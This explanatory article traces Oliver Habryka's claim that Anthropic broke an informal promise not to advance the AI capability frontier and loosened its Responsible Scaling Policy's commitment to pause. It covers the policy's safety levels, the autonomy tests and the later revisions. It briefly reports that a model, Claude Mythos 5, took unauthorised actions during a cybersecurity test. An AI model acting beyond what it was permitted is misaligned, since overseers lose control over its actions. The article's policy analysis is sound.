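# Oliver Habryka's case that Anthropic broke commitments and loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy

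## Habryka, Anthropic and the first Responsible Scaling Policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, broke faith with people who worry about the dangers of AI. He says Anthropic let them believe that it would not push the frontier of AI capability, and then pushed it. In his account, Anthropic also presented its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public document on the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable, as a binding promise to pause, and then loosened the policy until the promise was gone. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but adds that whoever breaks a promise must still answer for it.

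Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. The company issued the first version of the RSP in September 2023 and revised it several times before version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0, while the opening lines of the 2023 text called it "a public commitment to a concrete framework". Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the dispute is about how much the word "commitment" can mean in a document that Anthropic may rewrite.

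### The people and their interests

Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. From August 2021 to March 2023 Lightcone also ran an office for people working on threats to humanity's survival. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka, 2023) gives his reasons for closing it and shows his views before the RSP existed. In a message from October 2022 he wrote that people working on AI safety "should probably try to delay AI development somehow", even if that meant conflict with AI companies. In January 2023 he summed up Anthropic's plan as being the good guys, doing a lot of capabilities research to earn a seat at the table, and then behaving more carefully than everyone else. He did not think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt barely better able to judge their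 character than that of the people who had run FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed in fraud. His distrust therefore predates the policy by at least eight months, which matters where his account rests on his own recollection of conversations.

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, depends on donations, which came to about $3.1 million in 2025. It appeals to donors partly by citing its influence on how people think about AI, so it benefits from attention to Habryka's views. On his forum profile, under the name habryka, he says he has signed no agreements whose existence he cannot mention.

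Three members of Anthropic's staff answer him most often. Evan Hubinger is a research scientist who studies "model organisms of misalignment", AI models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) disclosed that he had helped draft the RSP, so he is defending his own work. Before joining Anthropic, he spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

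In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and spent months encouraging companies to adopt policies like the RSP. He disclosed at the time that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic after it had made the 2023 commitments, and led the work on version 3.0, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post on that version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one reader was astonished that so few participants mentioned money, since Karnofsky stands to become a billionaire by marriage if Anthropic sells shares to the public. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from most of his complaint and calls his comments on the RSP clear and consistent.

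Jason Clinton speaks for Anthropic on security, which matters because the hardest requirements in the RSP concern theft. He came from Google in April 2023 as Anthropic's first chief information security officer, and his Databricks conference biography, *Jason Clinton*, lists upholding the RSP among the work he promotes. The Stack reported that Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix for that post and kept Clinton as deputy. Clinton replied when Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, accused the company of a breach.

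Habryka also says that the staff who assured him the RSP was binding gained social licence to work at Anthropic and are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. He gives no figures for individuals.

### How version 1.0 worked

The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Anthropic thought a catastrophe could result either from someone using a model to build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or from a model acting and copying itself without human control.

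The policy centred on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of dangerous ability with two sets of safeguards. "Containment measures" applied to training or storing a model, and dealt mostly with the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. "Deployment measures" applied to using the model, inside or outside the company.

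| Level | Ability of the model | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, published model descriptions |
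| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Weights that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal, and that states can steal only at significant expense | Expert attacks on the safeguards that find no way to catastrophic misuse; automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Left open, for Anthropic to define before it trained an ASL-3 model | Left open | Left open |

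A model could reach ASL-3 either by making deliberate mass harm substantially easier than it already was with search engines and textbooks, or by passing half the tasks in a test of autonomy. Anthropic was still developing the tests for mass harm with biosecurity experts, and admitted that they were "fundamentally difficult". The autonomy tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm or planting a hidden flaw in another AI model, would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. The five autonomy tasks in the document were placeholders.

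The timing of tests also mattered, because a model grows more capable while it is still in training. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in training methods, and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin between the point where a model triggers them and the point where it becomes dangerous. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be within that margin. The sixfold figure was the weak point, because nobody knew how to measure the distance between passing a test and being dangerous, and Anthropic conceded that it was not possible to put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

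The dispute centers on a sentence that Anthropic printed in bold on the second page. It includes the words "we commit to pause the scaling" and committed Anthropic to doing that, holding back new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the level in question. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

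Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2 and pauses to test it after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The model passes three of the five autonomy tasks, or 60 per cent, which is above the threshold. Anthropic could continue training if it activated ASL-3 security, but that security is not ready, so training stops while staff assess how dangerous the model is.

The next step depends on what they find. If the tests were too cautious and the model is nowhere near ASL-3, staff write better tests, amend the policy through its formal procedure and resume training. If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays stopped until the ASL-3 security is in place and, under a separate commitment, until Anthropic has defined ASL-4 and the tests for it. If the model has passed the true threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and senior people including the chief executive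 and the head of security meet to decide whether the danger justifies deleting them.

Even after training finished, Anthropic could not release the model until world-class experts had attacked its safeguards and failed to extract seriously dangerous help. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Customers would keep the older models in the meantime. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and the policy set no limit on how long a pause could last.

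Anthropic makes every judgement in this example. Its staff run the tests, decide whether a test was too strict and determine when the security is good enough. A Responsible Scaling Officer had to report any deficiencies each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. The policy mentions external audits only in its rough sketch of ASL-4.

The board could approve amendments to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as a new level or a slightly modified set of tests. The one exception it named was a "situation of extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself would help in the defence. Anthropic could then envisage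 "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Ordinary commercial rivalry falls far short of the emergency the policy described. Anthropic also said, in a footnote on measuring risk, that it would not judge its own models more leniently because other companies' models were dangerous, since a catastrophic risk from theirs "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The board could rewrite any part of the policy, but the text gave readers little reason to expect it to do so because of competition. Williams and Freund also describe the emergency wording as narrow, and note that the second version broadened it. Critics and staff were soon arguing over whether such a document could bind Anthropic at all.

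### What the designers hoped for

Anthropic adopted the policy's format from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. The underlying idea, now usually called an if-then commitment, is that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or delay.

Part of the policy's appeal was that a company that may not scale until its security is good enough has a commercial reason to improve its security. Anthropic told the British government that the system "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues". If other companies adopted the same rule, they might compete to solve safety problems, which Anthropic called a "race to the top".

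The larger hope was that the policy would lead to regulation. Anthropic offered it to policymakers as "useful inspiration", and Hubinger described one way things could go well, though he said he did not necessarily expect it to happen by default. In his scenario, companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain abilities, and governments see the system working and turn it into law. By the time a model might be able to seize control from humans, researchers can inspect its inner workings well enough to tell whether it is safe, and the law blocks any company that cannot pass such an inspection.

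He had several arguments for starting with voluntary promises. Companies give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they will sign rules that restrict only later models. People who doubt that AI will become dangerous can sign too, because they expect the restrictions never to take effect. And governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most firms have accepted a standard and a few are ignoring it. He thought campaigners for a pause were asking for something too vague to enact. They presumably had some condition in mind for ending the pause, and could campaign to have it written into RSPs.

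Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion, though he was more pessimistic. In October 2023 he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built it soon. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, there would have been a legally enforced global pause, and he found it plausible that pauses and small steps forward should continue for decades. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce one that only some countries joined, or an honour system that only careful developers obeyed. He thought RSPs could lead to "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing", a passage that readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later quoted back at him. He also warned that governments might mistake RSPs for a sufficient answer, and said that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than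 anything companies imposed on themselves.

Version 1.0 had no escape clause as broad as the one Karnofsky suggested in a later report on if-then commitments. His clause would free a company from an early commitment if a competitor outside the scheme came close to building more capable models.

Habryka wanted a different policy. He recalled in 2026 that he was among those who argued around 2023 for telling policymakers that progress was already too fast and for limiting the computing power a company could use to train a model. Such a limit can be set without agreement on which abilities are dangerous or how to test for them.

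Other readers criticized the RSP itself. One commenter under Hubinger's post complained that the RSP's plan for ASL-4 essentially asked for trust, and that without government involvement it couldn't handle a race against less careful companies. Another feared that safety advocates would secure something they thought implied a later pause, but that companies would interpret it differently when the time came. This commenter proposed that each company publish separate policies, one for what it would do alone and others for what it would do if its competitors agreed to do the same. Anthropic made a similar distinction in version 3.0 of the RSP, more than two years later.

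The policy set an example more successfully than these critics might have guessed. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund trace parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to those frameworks.

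## The disputed promise not to push the capability frontier

Before the RSP existed, many people who worried about AI believed Anthropic had promised them that it would not push the capability frontier, meaning the abilities of the most capable AI models at a given time. They feared that when one company released a model better than all the others, its competitors would hurry to match it, and everyone would have less time to make the next models safe. Habryka thinks Anthropic broke this promise and says that is why he later questioned so many of its employees about whether the RSP was binding.

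Anthropic now pushes the capability frontier. Goldman and Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet*, credited the models Anthropic released in May 2025 with an edge over OpenAI's and Google's. In April 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called Claude Opus 4.6 "very clearly the frontier". As of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest publicly available models. It is still unclear what Anthropic promised and to whom.

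The promise people remember is mostly about which models Anthropic would release, rather than which it would train. Anthropic always said that it needed to work with models near the frontier, because some dangers might appear only in very capable systems.

### What people say they were told

The public statements are easy to check, but none of them is a promise. In 2022 Lucas Perry interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Amodei said "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than other organisations were building. He said Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

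In a March 2023 essay, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote in a blog post that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities".

Later in 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". A listener could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant to stay close to the leaders without getting ahead of them, although Amodei had also said that the company changed its behaviour when the race sped up.

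Some people recall stronger commitments from their own private conversations. The most important account comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. After talking to Amodei, he believed that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", words quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz's original statement is no longer online, though Raymond Arnold, who works with Habryka at Lightcone, says he saw it.

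Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his essays on AI, described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but give the public access only to "second-best models". It would wait for another company to release something better and then catch up. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He wrote this about seventeen months after the conversation and called it an impression.

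Ruben Bloom, another member of the LessWrong team, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees, not Amodei, told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about their working there. His wording is the most explicit of the accounts, but he published it about four years later, when he was already disappointed in the company, and he didn't name the employees.

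Hubinger remembers this differently. When he was trying to understand Anthropic's strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. The strategy seemed to him "more amorphous than that", a matter of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities in order to do safety research. Other employees gave an account closer to the critics'. When Arnold raised Moskovitz's belief with several of them at a social event, some said that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to holding back, but that doing so might have been among "our de facto strategic priorities at the time".

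Second-hand reports add little evidence. One critic of Anthropic wrote in 2025, without identifying his source, that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, had formed the same belief as Moskovitz. The Effective Altruism Forum post called restraint Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" and said it was "not a hard public commitment".

Gwern's conversation took place about a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Bloom's also date from 2022. Anthropic may well have intended to hold back, told people so, and changed its mind when OpenAI started the race. Amodei's remark to Patel fits that account. If that is what happened, Anthropic did not lie in 2022, but it never announced its change of plan to the people who had relied on the old one.

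In a leaked pitch, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics asked how it could seek such a lead while promising Moskovitz that it would avoid one. Gwern saw no contradiction, arguing that a company could build excellent models, release models slightly behind one rival's, and still be too far ahead for everyone else to catch. Others replied that investors being asked for a billion dollars would naturally take "anyone" to include OpenAI.

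### The release of Claude 3

The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company advertised the largest version, Opus, as better than GPT-4 on most common tests and as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also hypothesized that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. One LessWrong commenter thought that either Claude 3 did not outperform its rivals and the advertising was misleading, or it did and Anthropic had misled the people who expected it to hold back.

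Anthropic's comparison flattered Claude because its table mostly used scores from the original GPT-4, by then a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Readers who compiled the published results found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every test for which both models had scores. It also scored higher on 267 word puzzles from the *New York Times*, with 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus probably led on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but nobody had yet published a GPT-4 Turbo score for it.

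These results gave Anthropic's defenders a good case that Claude 3 had only caught up. One of them then used the model for a full day, found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics than its scores implied, and decided that it was advancing the frontier "at least a little". Such an advance would be a borderline case under a promise not to *meaningfully* advance the frontier.

In the LessWrong discussion of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. If the report is accurate, Anthropic did not think it was keeping to the limit that Moskovitz described. Another participant could imagine Anthropic having a private definition of "meaningfully"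 that its releases satisfied, but thought it deserved no credit for a definition it had never explained.

Some readers held that Anthropic had made its position clear in September 2023, since the RSP limited scaling by the safeguards the company had ready, not by what its competitors had released. This is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't explain why people should have noticed a change. One commenter who had believed the earlier promise took the RSP to be an additional restriction, and thought Anthropic would do any scaling responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier. Nothing in the policy contradicted that belief, so the commenter had no reason to give it up.

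### Habryka's exchange with Hubinger

In the spring of 2024, Habryka publicly asked Hubinger whether he had asked Anthropic's leaders to what extent they had been making "different (and plausibly contradictory) commitments to different interest groups". Habryka argued that anyone trying to judge whether their work at Anthropic does good needs to know what the company has promised to whom. He had earlier asked Hubinger privately to get better confirmation of those commitments, and said that Hubinger "wasn't interested at the time".

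Hubinger replied that he thought it was "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". He wrote that such things inevitably happen sometimes and that he was not particularly concerned. Habryka said he would take "pretty strong bets" that this was not what had happened, because he had talked to more people about it. He offered to work out terms for settling a bet.

Distortion in retelling could explain the general rumour, and perhaps what employees told Bloom, but not the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who both heard Amodei himself. Hubinger's explanation can still cover them if Amodei spoke loosely and both men read too much into his words, but then the fault lies much closer to the top of the company. Habryka's confidence rests on conversations he has not published, so nobody else can check its basis.

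Another participant in the thread set out three things that might have happened:

1. Anthropic's staff actively spread the idea that the company would not push the frontier. The commenter called this "clearly bad".
2. Staff knew that many people believed it and let the belief stand, perhaps because it helped the company. Nobody need have lied, so blame depends on whether Anthropic had a duty to correct a mistake from which it benefited.
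3. Staff didn't know that the belief was widespread, or heard it once or twice and thought little of it. Anthropic is then at fault only if it should have gone looking for such misunderstandings.

The commenter thought a company building potentially catastrophic technology did have these duties, especially if it wanted credit for being careful. The commenter predicted the same trouble over the RSP, with readers expecting a pause when a model reached ASL-3 and Anthropic answering that its leaders considered the safeguards sufficient.

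Bloom's testimony supports the idea that some staff spread the belief, though they may have sincerely held it. After March 2024, Anthropic could no longer credibly claim to be unaware of the belief, because its own employees were taking part in the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum post three months later still included the complaint that the company hadn't clarified its commitments, and Mowshowitz wrote in 2026 that he had seen no sign of anyone correcting the record. The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic let the belief stand after Claude 3. It is much less certain what its leaders knew before then.

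Arnold focused on Amodei, in a document he originally wrote for Anthropic's employees. The kindest explanation he considered was that Moskovitz and Gwern had read too much into what they heard, and that a reasonable bystander would say so. He also considered that Amodei might have communicated badly, in an understandable way that predictably left people confused, or might have changed his mind. Other possibilities were that Amodei chose vague words that would reassure an important backer without binding the company, that he lied, or that he was deceiving himself.

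Arnold thought that even bad communication was serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. He also argued that employees did not need to settle which reading was right, since every reading except the most charitable gave them reason to discount Amodei's other reassurances. Staff had told him that Amodei answered hard questions in internal meetings and that they found his answers compelling. Arnold replied that someone good at leaving clever people reassured but mistaken would make them feel the same way.

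### Intentions and commitments

The best defence of Anthropic is that nobody has produced a written promise. Even some of its harshest critics in 2024 acknowledged that, as far as they knew, the company had never publicly said it would stay behind the frontier. One sceptic found the idea implausible because almost no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep such a promise for long. Another commenter inferred from this that Anthropic had probably never made one. This inference is weak because commercial pressure was far lower before ChatGPT, and a promise of restraint would have looked much easier to keep then.

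Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the more careful argument. He has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. In 2025 he disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, that he was a friend of Habryka's, and that he had donated to Lightcone. Ngo distinguishes between a current intention, a commitment that extreme events might override, and a solemn vow. Someone who has only stated an intention may drop the plan when circumstances change, but a person who breaks a commitment owes something to those he invited to rely on it.

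Ngo thinks that people in Habryka's circle tend to treat stated intentions as vows and get very upset when the speaker changes course. His example was Anthropic's line about not wishing to advance the rate of AI capabilities, which critics had put into a song. He considered it an offhand remark about one of the company's motives, and said that "wish" often doesn't describe a plan. He suggested that listeners imagine the speaker prefacing any such statement by admitting that he doesn't really believe in plans and is making things up as he goes along.

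Ngo also argued that if Anthropic had only an intention, its supporters should have told people to join or fund it because it currently felt it would be good not to push the frontier, an argument that fewer people would have found persuasive.

His critics answered that the evidence was much more than one line in a blog post. They said several people had picked up the same belief from different members of staff over several years, and that the mistake, if it was one, always favoured Anthropic. One critic said employees had privately agreed that the company had implied this, but that it seemed wrong to name them. A defender of Ngo's view accepted this as some evidence, but said that an "implication" or "impression" is still much weaker than a commitment and could reflect wishful thinking, including among Anthropic's own staff.

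Moskovitz's account is the hardest to reconcile with Ngo's defence, because he remembers a commitment and was investing money. Gwern's is easier, because the policy Amodei described in conversation may have been only a current plan. Mowshowitz says that others made "major life decisions" based on what they had heard. If they did, and Anthropic's leaders knew it, the company owed them at least a clear notice when its plans changed, whichever word Amodei had used. One commenter proposed making this the rule for AI companies, so that a policy would hold until the company changed it, and the company would promise to tell everyone when it did.

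Amodei seems not to count the frontier remarks among Anthropic's commitments. In a discussion of the RSP at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well". Many employees told Habryka much the same when he said the company had broken its word on the frontier.

In an exchange quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka conceded that his evidence on the frontier promise is "largely private and so is externally ambiguous". He thinks the case over the RSP is much stronger because Anthropic's staff said publicly and in writing that the company had made an explicit commitment.

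## Did the policy bind Anthropic? Disputes and revisions, 2023 to 2025

The argument over whether the RSP bound Anthropic to anything began within weeks of its publication. In October 2023 a LessWrong commenter named Akash complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Hubinger, who had just published *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that the conditions were very clear and that "you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP". He quoted the policy's bolded sentence about pausing, its ASL-3 security requirement and its definition of an ASL-3 model. He also said he thought the conditions were too weak to prevent an existential catastrophe.

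Habryka took Akash's side. He accepted that the deployment measures were real, but they governed the use of finished models, which he saw as the source of little of the danger. He described the security measures as a checklist that Anthropic was confident it could complete. Completing it might be expensive, but he could not see a situation in which Anthropic wanted to keep scaling and was unable to. He compared this with OpenAI's statement that it would spend a substantial part of its computing power on alignment research while training its next model. He said it would be misleading to call that statement a commitment to pause.

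Hubinger answered that Anthropic had to have the security in place before it had an ASL-3 model, so if the model came first, scaling would stop until the security was ready. He granted that this was "a relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause" and that a lot depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4, but he maintained that it was still a commitment to pause under certain circumstances. Habryka called that summary "only barely denotatively true but not connotatively" and suggested they let the matter rest.

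The text supports Hubinger on the narrow point. Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" its containment measures. Another commenter had wondered whether the "and/or" in the bold sentence, elsewhere in the policy, let Anthropic delay a release while scaling internally, but the commitment to pause training offered no alternative. Anthropic also warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, which a company can't produce just by deciding to. Habryka's checklist argument therefore fails for those levels, though Anthropic had not yet written their requirements. He was largely right that money and effort would be enough for ASL-3, the only demanding level that had any requirements.

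One defender of the policy thought it should work this way, because a company that never has to stop if it prepares early has a reason to do so. A critic replied that if the standard is fairly easy to meet, talk of "concrete commitments" to pause gives people an overly optimistic impression, even when it is technically accurate. By this point the two sides mostly agreed about what Anthropic had written, but disagreed about how readers would understand the word "pause".

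### The prediction market

Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would lead to a pause, but he did not know whether Anthropic would announce it. He suggested a prediction market, and Habryka opened one on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The question was whether the security commitments in force on 28 October 2023 would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for a month or longer.

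Habryka and Hubinger were to resolve the market by consensus. If they disagreed, Habryka would go down a list of five other people, in a fixed order, until one responded. The third was Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic. Hubinger asked that the market not resolve to No before Anthropic reached ASL-4, because it wouldn't be clear until then whether a security pause had happened during ASL-3. Habryka agreed, but allowed it to resolve earlier if both thought the answer would no longer change, for instance because RSPs had ceased to exist.

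Someone asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments with others. Habryka, who had bet on No, said that new commitments could still produce a Yes if they were roughly stronger across the board and so included the old ones. If Anthropic changed them in various other ways, he would choose No, "since then the current commitments did indeed not really matter". His argument with Hubinger had been about whether the conditions were too easy to meet, but this rule also covered the possibility that Anthropic would rewrite them.

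In late 2023, traders on a prediction market put the chance of a pause at about 35 per cent. That was high enough to make one critic who agreed with Habryka wonder whether the security commitment was more concrete than it looked. The traders' estimate later fell to 21 and then 11 per cent, by which time only 29 people had traded.

Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic did eventually pause, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. That pause might be long enough for the market, but it had a different cause, and Anthropic had long since replaced its October 2023 commitments by then.

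### Version 2.0 and its triggers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and said the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The table lists the changes that critics of this and later versions describe as loosening. Most of the detailed criticism at the time came from people other than Habryka.

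| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | 1.0: for autonomy, a "50% aggregate success rate" on listed tasks | 2.0: Anthropic is "unable to make the required showing" that the model is far enough below a threshold |
| Safeguards not ready in time | 1.0: "pause the scaling" and/or delay new models | 2.0: "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
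| Less careful competitors | 1.0: loosening only in a "situation of extreme emergency" | 2.0: Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" |
| ASL-4 | 1.0: "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | 2.0: "currently working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" |
| Theft by insiders | 2.0: controls against "most insider risk" | 2.2: controls against "basic insider risk" |

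Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) raised the threshold for autonomy considerably. Version 1.0 had required ASL-3 safeguards once a model passed half of its two-to-eight-hour autonomy tasks. The 2024 policy made the ability to do a wide range of software tasks of that length a checkpoint, by which Anthropic aimed to "have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. The threshold itself became the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. The old and new tasks are only roughly comparable, because the old ones were about a model surviving and copying itself and the new ones are about programming. But at a similar level of difficulty, Anthropic had replaced a requirement with an aim. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

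One LessWrong commenter complained that the "if" in the if-then commitments had become a matter of opinion, because the old trigger at least depended on the result of a particular test, while the new one depended on an internal process that Anthropic barely described. The commenter read "unable to make the required showing" as a euphemism for "might be terribly dangerous". After others objected, the commenter withdrew a related charge, accepting that the policy's first version hadn't required Anthropic to specify all its tests in advance either.

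This complaint has a good answer in version 2.0, which required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. That put the burden of proof on Anthropic, as several critics had wanted in 2023. The rule made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, though it had not established that it had. But Anthropic's own staff still decided whether the evidence of safety was good enough.

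Critics also disagreed about the security requirements. Version 1.0 listed particular measures, such as centralised storage of the weights, and Anthropic promised a fuller list after the research organisation RAND published a report on securing them. The report came out in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list. Version 2.0 instead specified the kinds of attacker Anthropic had to withstand and how it would check its defences. One critic first called this too vague, then changed his mind, concluding that nobody knew early enough which measures would be best and that promising particular ones would waste resources. In Version 2.0, Anthropic also expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security, but it had reported about 8 per cent that spring, so this required little more than it was already doing.

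The escape clause, 7.1.7, is harder to defend as a clarification. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that situation, but it had rejected the same reasoning in version 1.0, in its footnote on measuring risk. Karnofsky later said that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. That is true from October 2024, but the 2023 text contained only the clause about extreme emergencies.

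Even so, the commitment to pause remained in some form after the revisions. Williams and Freund say the policy in force before version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before training models at the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that it might have abandoned this promise, because the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson told him the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision. The main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss it.

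Hubinger, by then head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, answered the charge with "This is false". He pointed to two ASL-4 thresholds in the policy, one for AI research and one for models that could help state weapons programmes, and said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it. Both thresholds came from version 2.1, in which Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels and added the weapons threshold.

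Lovely then added Anthropic's point about the thresholds to his article, but maintained that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the policy still lacked. Hubinger could reply that Anthropic described the tests it ran in the document it published with the model. Hubinger was right about the thresholds. The remaining gap concerned safeguards. According to a footnote in version 1.0, an ASL is "primarily" a set of safety measures, and in May 2025 Anthropic had not settled what measures ASL-4 would require. The formal promise mentioned only evaluations, so Anthropic had met most of its literal terms by the time of the release, though it is not clear that it had done so before training.

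One commenter suggested that Anthropic hadn't technically broken the promise, because it had never determined that Claude Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model and was only treating it as one. This would be a poor defence, because it would let Anthropic postpone defining ASL-4 for as long as it remained uncertain whether a model was ASL-3.

### Narrower security requirements before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy. Until then, ASL-3 security had to protect against theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In a change Anthropic described as minor, the new version also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which the company defined as insiders who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

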